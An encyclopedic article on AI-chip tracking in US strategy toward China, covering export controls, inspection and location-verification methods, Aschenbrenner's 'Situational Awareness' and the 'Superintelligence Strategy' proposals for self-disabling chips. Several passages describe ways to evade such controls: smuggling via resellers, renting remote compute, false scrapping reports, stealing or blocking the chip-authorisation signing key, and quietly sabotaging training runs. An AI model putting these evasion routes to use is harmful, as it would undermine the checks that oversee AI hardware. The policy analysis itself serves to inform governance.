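# Chip tracking in United States strategies for AI dominance over China

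## Export controls and what it means to track a chip

Chip tracking means any way of knowing where advanced AI chips are and who holds them. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of these chips to China, hoping to stay ahead of it in artificial intelligence. Officials can enforce the controls only if they have some idea where the chips went. Four American plans for AI rely on that knowledge, though for quite different purposes: Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), the White House's AI Action Plan (2025) and Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 (2026).

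### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run large AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of huge amounts of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip can do far more of it at once than an ordinary processor. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. When analysts add up chips of different makes, they commonly count in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, a Hopper chip that came out in 2022 at about $34,000. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, leading projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million in all by late 2025. The computing power these chips supply is called compute.

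Besides compute, a developer needs data and algorithms, which are hard to control because they are easy to copy and can be emailed across borders. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute differs from them in four ways. It is detectable, because large-scale training uses thousands of chips, which fill a building and draw a lot of power. (One chip at full load uses around 1,000 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need 100 megawatts, excluding cooling.) It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object. It is quantifiable, because anyone who knows how many chips a firm has and how fast each one runs can calculate the total. Finally, very few companies can make the chips.

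A cluster is easier to detect than individual chips, since a server with eight H100s fits in a crate. But even a cluster may not be obvious from above. Sastry and colleagues caution that most large data centres hold general-purpose machines, so a satellite image may not show whether a building is used for AI, and that a determined government could build underground if it accepted the cost. They add that better algorithms and better hardware could weaken rules based on compute, as could the incentive those rules give buyers to evade them.

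The fourth property, the concentration of supply, gives the United States its leverage. Nvidia, a Californian company, accounts for over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, by Epoch AI's count, and three other American companies, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the rest. These companies have their chips made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), whose factories, mostly in Taiwan, produce nearly all of the world's supply. TSMC also essentially controls the packaging step that joins the processor to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that etch the finest features, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The United States can restrict chips made in Taiwan because its rules cover certain foreign-made goods that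 depend on American technology. The Chinese company Huawei also designs AI chips, but those rules restricted its access to TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its chips made up about 6 per cent of the total in 2025.

### How export controls work

Export controls are rules on which goods may go to which countries and users, and under what licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. A company that wants to ship an AI chip checks the chip's classification, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If the rules require a licence, the company applies to BIS, which can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS also sets the policy for reviewing applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it refuses them by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing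 Commodities* (2026) moved some chips bound for China from that policy to case-by-case review.

The obligation continues after a chip leaves the United States. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the official formula that "the law follows the goods", which means that a foreign firm that resells a controlled chip is also liable under American law. BIS can impose a civil penalty on that firm on its own authority, but an arrest requires an indictment from the Justice Department and then extradition.

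An original seller, such as Nvidia or a server builder, faces less legal risk because it is liable for a later resale only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS interprets "knowledge" somewhat broadly in its guidance. A red flag, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, creates a duty to ask, and a company may not avoid learning what the chips are for by telling sales staff to discourage talk of it. Even so, the standard gives sellers good reason to vet customers carefully before a sale but little reason to track the chips afterwards.

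After Nvidia sells a chip, it often passes through other companies before reaching its user. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which mount the chips in complete machines. Others buy through a longer chain, in which a distributor sells to a reseller, which then sells to whoever runs the data centre. There are only a few major distributors, but the resellers are numerous, mostly small, and spread around the world. The American government tends to lose track of chips among these resellers.

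The reason is partly paperwork. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter files the shipment's details electronically, and BIS can read the filing. A later sale from one foreign company to another is recorded in those companies' own books, which BIS may be unable to see without a foreign government's help. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's records show total shipments over time, not current stock. BIS could know that a firm in Singapore had received five thousand chips over three years without knowing how many were still there. Only one class of foreign buyer, the pre-approved data centres that BIS calls Data Center Validated End Users, must keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

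Diversion is the movement of a legally sold chip to a place or user outside its authorisation, and smuggling is deliberate diversion. The quantities are uncertain, but Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. BIS has a small budget and old technology for enforcing the controls, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would fully make up the shortfall.

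A Chinese company could also use American chips in another country by renting access to them over the internet. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power this way was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore keep every chip it had bought, pass any inspection, and still sell the chips' computing power to a customer in Beijing. BIS did not limit this practice until November 2026.

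### The controls from 2022 to 2025

Before October 2022, American controls on Chinese computing targeted chipmaking equipment and particular companies. That month, BIS restricted advanced AI chips as a class. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that stayed within the new limits, and BIS tightened the rules in 2023 to cover them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies paper by Barath Harithas, puts the number of A800s and H800s that reached China at about 790,000. Nvidia followed them with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20, which BIS added to the controls in April 2025. Chinese firms bought all these chips lawfully, so no tracking system would have stopped the sales.

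In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a much wider rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have been largely free to buy chips, China and other arms-embargoed countries would have been shut out, and a large middle group would have faced caps on how much compute they could import. The rule also put controls on the weights of certain advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. To enforce a cap for each country, BIS would have had to keep count of chips across most of the world, not just on routes to China.

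The Framework never took practical effect. Companies were to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told enforcement officers to ignore it in the meantime. The administration objected that the rule's requirements were burdensome and that it insulted dozens of countries "downgraded" to a second tier. In *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Janet Egan also recalled a backlash from allies and partners. The older controls on China stayed in place, and on the day of the announcement BIS published guidance for American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion.

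The formal repeal took another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule of 19 November 2026, which removed most of the Framework. With that rule, BIS gave up worldwide licensing and returned to licensing exports to places where it saw a risk of diversion. It added a licence requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excluded qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

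### Four ways to track a chip

Officials and companies have four broad means of finding out where a chip is.

- **Records:** someone follows the chip through licences, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs.
- **Inspections:** someone visits the data centre, or looks round it by live video, and checks serial numbers against a list.
- **Trackers in shipments:** a small device travels with the goods and reports its position on the way.
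- **Location verification:** after the sale, the chip itself supplies evidence that it is in the country or site where it is supposed to be, in the leading version by answering a timed signal from a server at a known place.

Document checks are cheap, but Avellar and Grunewald rate their effectiveness as low because a smuggler can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. They think the checks are mainly useful for confirming that American firms are not themselves selling to forbidden customers. The other methods still depend on records, however. An inspector who does not know which serial numbers should be in a building can do little more than notice that it looks too empty.

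Inspections score high but are expensive in staff and travel, so the two authors would save them for risky exports and for cases where something already looks wrong. They also propose a variant in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give each owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, too little time to bring it back from another country. They argue that this would burden owners only slightly, since data centres already replace faulty chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent were replaced each year. However, BIS would have to build a central register of who owns which chip.

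Location verification would show where a chip is almost continuously and at low cost, but only once the chip has power and a network connection. A tracker in the shipment covers the journey before that, but stops being useful when somebody unpacks the server and throws away the box. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend combining methods, with timed signals as a first alarm and video or a visit to follow when the alarm goes off. These checks only provide information, so someone still has to investigate and impose penalties, or stop selling to the buyer.

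### A lead and a cap

One use of knowing where chips are is to enforce restrictions on a particular country's access, such as American export controls on China. These controls aim to protect the United States' lead over China, measured in compute or in months of model capability.

Harithas forecast that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. He argued for looking instead at whether China could gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the best American one. The largest American training runs of the time used about 100,000 chips, or about 2 per cent of his forecast for China, and he thought China could already gather that many. On this view, a modest amount of smuggling could close much of the gap in capability while barely changing the gap in total compute, provided that the chips all went to the same laboratory.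 Harithas did not expect this to last, because he supposed that a leading model might need millions of chips by 2030, and a patchwork of smuggled and second-rate hardware would then be inadequate.

The other use is to enforce a capability cap, which is a limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build, including the country that enforces it. Sastry and colleagues discuss tools that would suit such a cap, such as an international register of AI chips or physical limits on how many chips an owner can link together. Avellar and Grunewald, writing about export controls, add that their methods could help to monitor a future international agreement on AI.

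Enforcing a cap might take much the same equipment as keeping a lead, but far more of it. To keep a lead, BIS needs to track only the chips that go abroad. A cap would also require counting the chips inside the United States, and probably learning what they are computing, since a chip in its authorised location can still be used in a forbidden training run. The United States took a small step towards counting its own chips in October 2023, when an executive order required companies to report the location and total computing power of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025 but kept the export controls on China.

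## Situational Awareness: guarding secrets before counting chips

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep a long lead over China in AI, but he expected export controls on chips to supply only a small part of it. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays forecasting that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could arrive by 2027. He expected its owners to then use it for AI research, which would produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, by about 2030. He approved of the export controls but proposed no system for tracking where exported chips went.

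### A lead of years

*Situational Awareness* begins its case for an American lead in AI with military power. Aschenbrenner thinks that billions of automated scientists could make a century's progress in weapons in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates that the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even allow the leader to find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers and destroy its nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them.

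The United States had an enormous technological advantage in Afghanistan and still withdrew in 2021, because it was fighting for limited aims and was not willing to do whatever it took to achieve them. This is evidence against the idea that a technological lead would decide every conflict. It weakens the rest of Aschenbrenner's argument less, because much of that argument requires only that governments fear falling behind.

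*Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of months might be enough to win if AI research speeds up as sharply as it predicts. It calls for a lead of about two years to leave time for caution, because nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much cleverer than their makers. The United States could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to work on that problem, for instance by pausing for six months at a critical point, or by moving a large share of its compute from building stronger models to research on keeping them under control. With a lead of only two months, it would be too afraid of China to pause.

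It isn't obvious that the leader would use its lead to slow down. A government that believes a few months could decide a war may be reluctant to delay for six, especially if it is unsure how far its rival has got. Competing companies face the same problem, which is one reason Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the leading American labs will merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-led effort by 2027 or 2028, with a single chain of command that could order a delay. The essay *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts his main premises but disputes that a government takeover follows from them. Without a takeover, several companies would have to agree to slow down together.

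### How China could catch up

In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought Chinese labs were well behind but could catch up by building bigger clusters than the Americans and stealing American methods.

Aschenbrenner did not expect a lack of access to advanced chips to stop China. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC could already make chips on a 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia had used for the A100 before moving to a newer process for the H100. SMIC used its process to make Huawei's Ascend 910B, which performed about as well as an A100 and cost around 120,000 yuan, or $17,000. An H100 did perhaps three times as much work for $20,000 to $25,000. The Chinese chip therefore cost two to three times as much for the same performance, which he thought a determined government could afford.

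On Aschenbrenner's figures, tripling the cost of manufacturing chips would add less than a quarter to the cost of a data centre, if the seller made the same profit on each chip. He estimated that manufacturing, including memory and packaging, accounted for less than 20 per cent of what Nvidia charged for a chip, so tripling it would add at most 40 per cent to the chip's price. He put chips at 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. He admitted that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce.

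He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had the advantage in electricity. A trillion-dollar training cluster, which he projected for about 2030, would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

### What the secrets are worth

The security chapter of *Situational Awareness* gives a rough estimate of the value of the algorithmic secrets China could steal, which are methods that let a lab get more capability out of the same chips. Aschenbrenner estimated that these methods were improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, so each year a lab needed only about a third as much compute as the year before to get the same result. Over the three or four years he thought remained before AGI, that would compound to a factor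 of between 30 and 100, with other improvements on top. He settled on an estimate that American labs would have the equivalent of a cluster 10 to 100 times larger if they could keep their methods secret.

Export controls, by contrast, raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs by "perhaps" a factor of three. Both numbers are guesses, but they explain his priorities. If a single year's progress in algorithms leaked, it would be enough to cancel out the controls.

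Aschenbrenner thought the labs' secrets were already leaking. Thousands of people at the labs had access to important secrets, with almost no background checks. Even at Google, which probably had the best security, an engineer copied AI code into Apple Notes, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, according to the US indictment. Some people doubt that stolen methods would help much without the practical knowledge of the engineers who developed them. Aschenbrenner replied that Chinese labs already knew how to run large training runs, and that somebody could explain the missing ideas in an hour-long phone call.

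Theft of a finished model's weights would be worse. If China stole the weights of a system that could do AI research, it could start automating its own research at once, however far behind it had been. Aschenbrenner's remedies include data centres cut off from outside networks, guards, strict vetting of staff and help from the intelligence agencies. He concedes that these measures would slow research, but he would rather American labs work at 90 per cent speed and keep their results than work at full speed and have them stolen.

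Weights still need chips to run on, however, and millions of automated researchers would need a great many. Secrets and chips also multiply each other's effect. If American labs have three times as much compute as Chinese labs and methods 30 times as efficient, their combined advantage is a factor of 90. If China then steals the methods, the Americans keep only the factor of three from the chips. Aschenbrenner was right, on his own numbers, to put secrets first, but a government that doubted it could keep them would have more reason to track its chips.

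### Chinese chips since 2024

Aschenbrenner's judgement that 7-nanometre manufacturing would be good enough has held up only in part. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon) a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that Chinese chips still used Western high-bandwidth memory and wondered why the United States had not restricted it. The United States introduced restrictions in December 2024.

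High-bandwidth memory then became the bottleneck. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) describes Chinese companies buying it on the grey market for several times what others pay. Huawei raised the price of its newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan. Epoch AI estimates that even with smuggled and stockpiled memory, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

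Aschenbrenner treated the controls mainly as an increase in the price of chips, which China could pay. A shortage is harder to overcome, because even a buyer with plenty of money has to find a seller. Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in output is now at least 25 to 1, well inside the range he estimated for the advantage from secrets. The gap between the United States and China is smaller, since China has other chipmakers and other sources of chips, and Nvidia sells much of its output outside the United States. Still, his factor of three looks too low for the effect the controls can have once they also cover memory.

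The shortage also makes each smuggled chip more valuable to China, as does the poor software for Chinese chips, and this strengthens the case for tracking. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* forecasts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, partly because the programming tools for Chinese chips are unstable and badly documented.

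How long the controls must hold depends on when superintelligence arrives. Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. If AGI arrives later, China will have more time to build up its industry. Epoch AI expects growing Chinese memory production to narrow that shortage by 2030, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's.

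Washington has since relaxed some of the controls that Aschenbrenner praised. The switch to case-by-case review in January 2026 covered the H200, a more powerful relative of the H100, and officials later approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval.

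As with the A800 and H800, these sales were lawful, so tracking could not have stopped them. Later, in November 2026, BIS restricted remote access to American chips, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same month that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

### Where the largest clusters should stand

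Aschenbrenner did care a great deal about the location of the clusters on which companies would train and run AGI. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he projected that the largest training cluster would grow from about 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2022 to a million in 2026 and 100 million in 2030. American companies were struggling to find enough power at home, and Gulf monarchies were offering them land, money and electricity. He mentioned a rumour of a cluster in Kuwait with 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

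He wanted these clusters in the United States, or at least in close democratic allies. A host government with physical access to the machines could steal the weights more easily and perhaps pass them to China. It could also seize the data centre and build AGI itself. Even the threat of doing either would give it leverage over American policy, as oil producers had in the 1970s. He worried less about chip factories abroad, which he compared to foreign uranium deposits. He likened building an AGI data centre abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there.

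Chip tracking addresses a different problem. A building that uses as much power as a large nuclear reactor can be found without a timed signal, and the American company that put it there already knows where it is. Aschenbrenner did not want the chips in the Gulf, and a location check would confirm that they were still there. It could reveal that somebody had moved them to China, but it could not stop the host from taking over the site or copying the weights.

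His solution was to make it easier to build at home, above all with natural gas. He calculated that about 1,200 new wells and $100 billion in power plants could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster, and he thought efficient gas plants would take about two years to build. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his predictions, Dubach credits him with seeing early that power would be the main constraint. But Dubach notes that the wait for large gas turbines reached six years, so the remedy has proved slower than Aschenbrenner hoped.

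The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), although Washington has since backed big chip deals in the Gulf. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) recounts how Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, a more direct danger than theft or seizure. The attacks support Aschenbrenner's preference for American sites, though he mainly feared the host governments.

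### Why not a treaty?

Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty between the United States and China to slow down a dangerous AI race would be unstable. He compares it to nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. Either side would have gained little by secretly building some more, because the other could still retaliate. Had they disarmed almost completely, a few hidden bombs could have overturned the balance. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble the near-total disarmament. If a lead of months is decisive, a country that secretly starts a crash programme could win outright, and any government worried enough to sign the treaty would also understand how much it could gain by breaking it.

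The argument depends on how fast a country that cheated could pull ahead and how soon the others would notice. Chip tracking might help them notice, since a crash programme would need very many chips, but Aschenbrenner does not discuss this. He would rather the United States negotiated from a position of strength. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China and others a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. He models this on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors account for nuclear material. A similar arrangement for AI would presumably require some accounting for chips. It would not be a capability cap, because the United States would keep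 its own superintelligence.

Critics of this kind of strategy argue that it could start the race that Aschenbrenner wants America to win. If American leaders announce that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else, China has reason to hurry, take less care, and attack American data centres before the United States succeeds. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for such first strikes, and he would offer the deal partly to prevent a desperate attempt at sabotage. But he would wait to offer it until China was clearly losing, when it would be most tempted to attack.

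Aschenbrenner answers that China will race anyway, once its leaders understand what AGI would mean for their power. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are some evidence against that prediction. A government in an all-out race would probably have let in 600,000 powerful chips, especially when its own companies were short of compute. Perhaps Chinese leaders do not yet see AI as Aschenbrenner does, in which case loud American talk of winning could help change their minds. They may also be willing to fall behind for a few years to stop depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

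## Superintelligence Strategy: treating AI chips like enriched uranium

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that the United States could get far enough ahead to offer China terms, because they expect China to sabotage an American superintelligence project first. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025, nine months after *Situational Awareness*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. They want governments to know where every high-end AI chip is and to guard the chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. Their plan fits awkwardly among strategies for American dominance, because they think seeking dominance through superintelligence would be a mistake.

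*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence would discourage the major powers from racing to superintelligence, because each could wreck the others' projects. Nonproliferation would keep dangerous AI away from people whom threats would not deter. Competitiveness means building national strength in more ordinary ways, such as making chips and drones at home.

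"Superintelligence Strategy" puts chip tracking under nonproliferation, as part of what it calls compute security, which means reliably knowing where AI chips are and preventing their smuggling. Nonproliferation also includes information security, which protects model weights and research ideas, and AI security, which stops customers from misusing a company's models. An appendix suggests how to measure progress on each part of the plan, using the number of high-end chips in unknown locations for compute security and the share of high-end chips that a country makes at home for economic strength.

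### The case against an American monopoly

The same appendix cites *Situational Awareness* as a call to seize a "strategic monopoly" through superintelligence. The three authors think China would see any such attempt as a threat to its survival. If the United States controlled a superintelligence, it might find a way to defeat China's nuclear deterrent. If it lost control, China would be in danger along with everyone else. Chinese leaders would therefore try to stop the project before it finished.

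China would have plenty of ways to sabotage an American AI project. Its spies could read a company's internal messages, and its hackers could quietly spoil a training run. Training runs are unpredictable enough that engineers might blame ordinary faults. If that failed, China could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the building. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and China could sabotage it during construction. The United States could do the same to a Chinese project. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It proposes that both sides acknowledge the situation and keep it stable, for instance by building large data centres far from cities.

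In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks added that the race had become too close for the United States to count on a substantial lead. He also thought the labs could not keep secrets from China. He said that one undisclosed flaw in Slack, the messaging app, would expose most of the leading companies. A double-digit percentage of their top researchers are Chinese nationals, he added, and Beijing could put pressure on them through their families, but dismissing these researchers would badly damage American research. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends enough security to stop a well-funded terrorist group, without trying to stop a superpower.

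If Hendrycks is right about this, the United States has already lost the larger source of advantage that Aschenbrenner described, and most of what remains is chips. But Hendrycks would rather see the two countries compete in robotics, drones and chip production than have the United States use its chips to win the AI race.

Critics doubt that MAIM would restrain anyone. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that AI progress has no red line as clear as a nuclear attack is for nuclear deterrence, so it is less obvious when a rival should act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet the usual conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

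Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name a red line, which is the point at which AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to intervene. They also argue that a vague threat can work, since nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. But a rival's progress towards superintelligence may be harder to recognise than an attack on a power grid, which weakens the comparison.

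The dispute matters for chip tracking because the plan relies mainly on deterrence to restrain China. If sabotage could delay a Chinese project by only a few weeks, the United States would have to rely on something else, most obviously a lead in compute.

### From the licence to the scrapyard

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a tracking system that starts with records. A company selling high-end AI chips would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. A firm with a good track record might be exempted if it reported every resale or relocation to the authorities. If resellers told the truth, BIS could use these reports to see who currently held the chips, which it cannot do from its shipment records.

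*Superintelligence Strategy* refers to tracking "every AI chip", which BIS could not do with export licences alone, since a sale from one American company to another is not an export. The US government has since moved in the opposite direction by abandoning the Biden administration's plan for worldwide licences.

To catch people who lie on the forms, the government would hire more officers to visit data centres and compare the chips there with the declared inventory. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives the hypothetical example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them to China, where a visit to the facility would reveal that the chips were missing. Between visits, tamper-evident cameras would monitor the servers, like those used to monitor nuclear material. The cameras can show that nobody has removed a server, but an inspector has to confirm what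 was in it to begin with. Anyone caught with unauthorised chips could face a fine, criminal charges or a ban on future purchases.

Cameras work only at sites inspectors know about. *Superintelligence Strategy* says satellites can easily find the others, but this is doubtful for small sites. A cluster of a thousand chips needs about one megawatt before cooling, no more than a large office building might use. Satellites would help more in finding a secret national project than a terrorist group's cluster.

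The last step is verified scrapping. Somebody would have to confirm the disposal of a broken or obsolete chip before its owner could remove it from the inventory, as with chemical or nuclear material. Otherwise the owner could report working chips as broken and sell them. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a data centre with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, so a few dozen false reports might pass unnoticed. The risk is larger when a company upgrades and disposes of tens of thousands of working chips at once.

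### Chips that switch themselves off

Unlike uranium, chips run software, so *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes changing their firmware, the code closest to the hardware, which a manufacturer can update without redesigning the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has security features that protect customers' data and let a chip prove that its software is unaltered. The paper proposes adapting these features for national security.

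With new firmware, a chip could report its location by timing signals from several known places, accurately enough to identify the country in most cases. If it had crossed a forbidden border, it could slow down or stop working. Seals and motion sensors, which a manufacturer would have to add to the hardware, could trigger the same response if somebody opened the chip's casing or carried the chip away.

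*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests periodic authorisation. The provider would send each chip a cryptographically signed permission, valid for a limited time, and would renew it only if the chip could prove that nobody had moved it or tampered with it. With monthly renewals, a stolen chip would stop working within a month, even if a smuggler kept it offline. If chips only had to report their location, a smuggler could hide one by taking it offline and still use it.

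*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes restricting what a chip can do even where it is allowed to be. A chip might connect only to others on an approved list, which would prevent an owner from secretly joining many small purchases into one large cluster. Or it might run finished models but not train new ones without further permission. The paper presents these restrictions as a way to prevent destabilising AI projects outside agreed limits. They go well beyond stopping smugglers, since they could also enforce a capability cap on law-abiding owners.

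Any such mechanism creates a new target for hackers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. Officials promised that the chip was secure, but a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in it in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used it.

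Self-disabling chips are vulnerable to attacks on their renewal system, a different danger from eavesdropping. Someone who stole the provider's signing key could keep smuggled chips running, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down data centres across the United States. If the great powers were preparing to sabotage each other's AI, the renewal system would be one of China's first targets. Foreign customers might also hesitate to buy hardware that an American company could turn off, and some would consider Chinese chips instead.

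Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say firmware would supplement export controls by reducing the expected number of smuggled chips that work, though they do not claim it would be foolproof. They expect the protection to improve as owners replace old chips with new ones that have better security built in.

### Terrorists, rogue states and China

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on compute security to stop people who may not care about retaliation. Its example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The paper argues that a similar group could attempt something far worse with an AI system as capable as an expert virologist. It also warns that a reckless government or an extremist faction with a large stock of chips would upset the balance between the great powers, which depends on each side behaving rationally.

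When Hendrycks announced the paper, he distinguished between denying compute to terrorists and denying it to powerful states. He thought the second aim was worth considering but said the paper focused on keeping large amounts of compute from rogue states and non-state groups.

China nevertheless appears in the smuggling example, as the place where the chips from Singapore end up. "Superintelligence Strategy" also presents China as a possible partner, and expresses hope that if the United States starts treating AI chips like uranium, China will do the same with its own. It compares this to the 1990s, when the United States helped Russia secure nuclear and chemical materials left over from the Soviet Union because neither country wanted terrorists to get them.

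China would have little reason to join such an arrangement if that meant sharing its chip register with the United States, which would be using the same kind of information to cut off China's supply. An honest register would list the smuggled chips that, by Epoch AI's estimate, supply about a third of China's compute, and it might reveal how they got there. China could still keep a private register to help guard against theft.

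The paper comes closest to the usual argument for export controls in its chapter on competitiveness. In the April 2025 version, a diagram lists "domestic manufacturing and export controls" together as ways to guarantee access to AI chips. The text then introduces "a restrictive rather than constructive AI chip strategy", but the next section is about visas for AI scientists. The chapter does not explain how restricting exports would strengthen the United States or how much tracking this would need.

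Superintelligence Strategy says much more about factories. It predicts that a country's economic power will depend increasingly on how many AI chips it has, and notes that nearly all the best ones come from Taiwan. Every year, China has been spending the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidised domestic chip making. If China invaded Taiwan, the West would lose its supply of new chips while Chinese factories kept working, and China could take a decisive lead. Tracking existing chips would not replace the lost supply. The paper recommends subsidising factories at home to prevent China from gaining that lead.

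### How far a chip resembles uranium

Advanced AI chips are like enriched uranium in that very few organisations can produce them, and production requires large, specialised plants. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) reject most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons but accept this one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang add that compute largely determines how capable a model is, just as the amount of fissile material affects the power of a bomb. They cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute that went into a model and its performance on standard tests.

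That correlation compares models with one another and does not mean that a given ability will always need the same amount of compute. If methods improve as fast as Aschenbrenner estimated, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. Nuclear weapons design has never improved so quickly. To keep a particular ability out of reach, inspectors would have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips.

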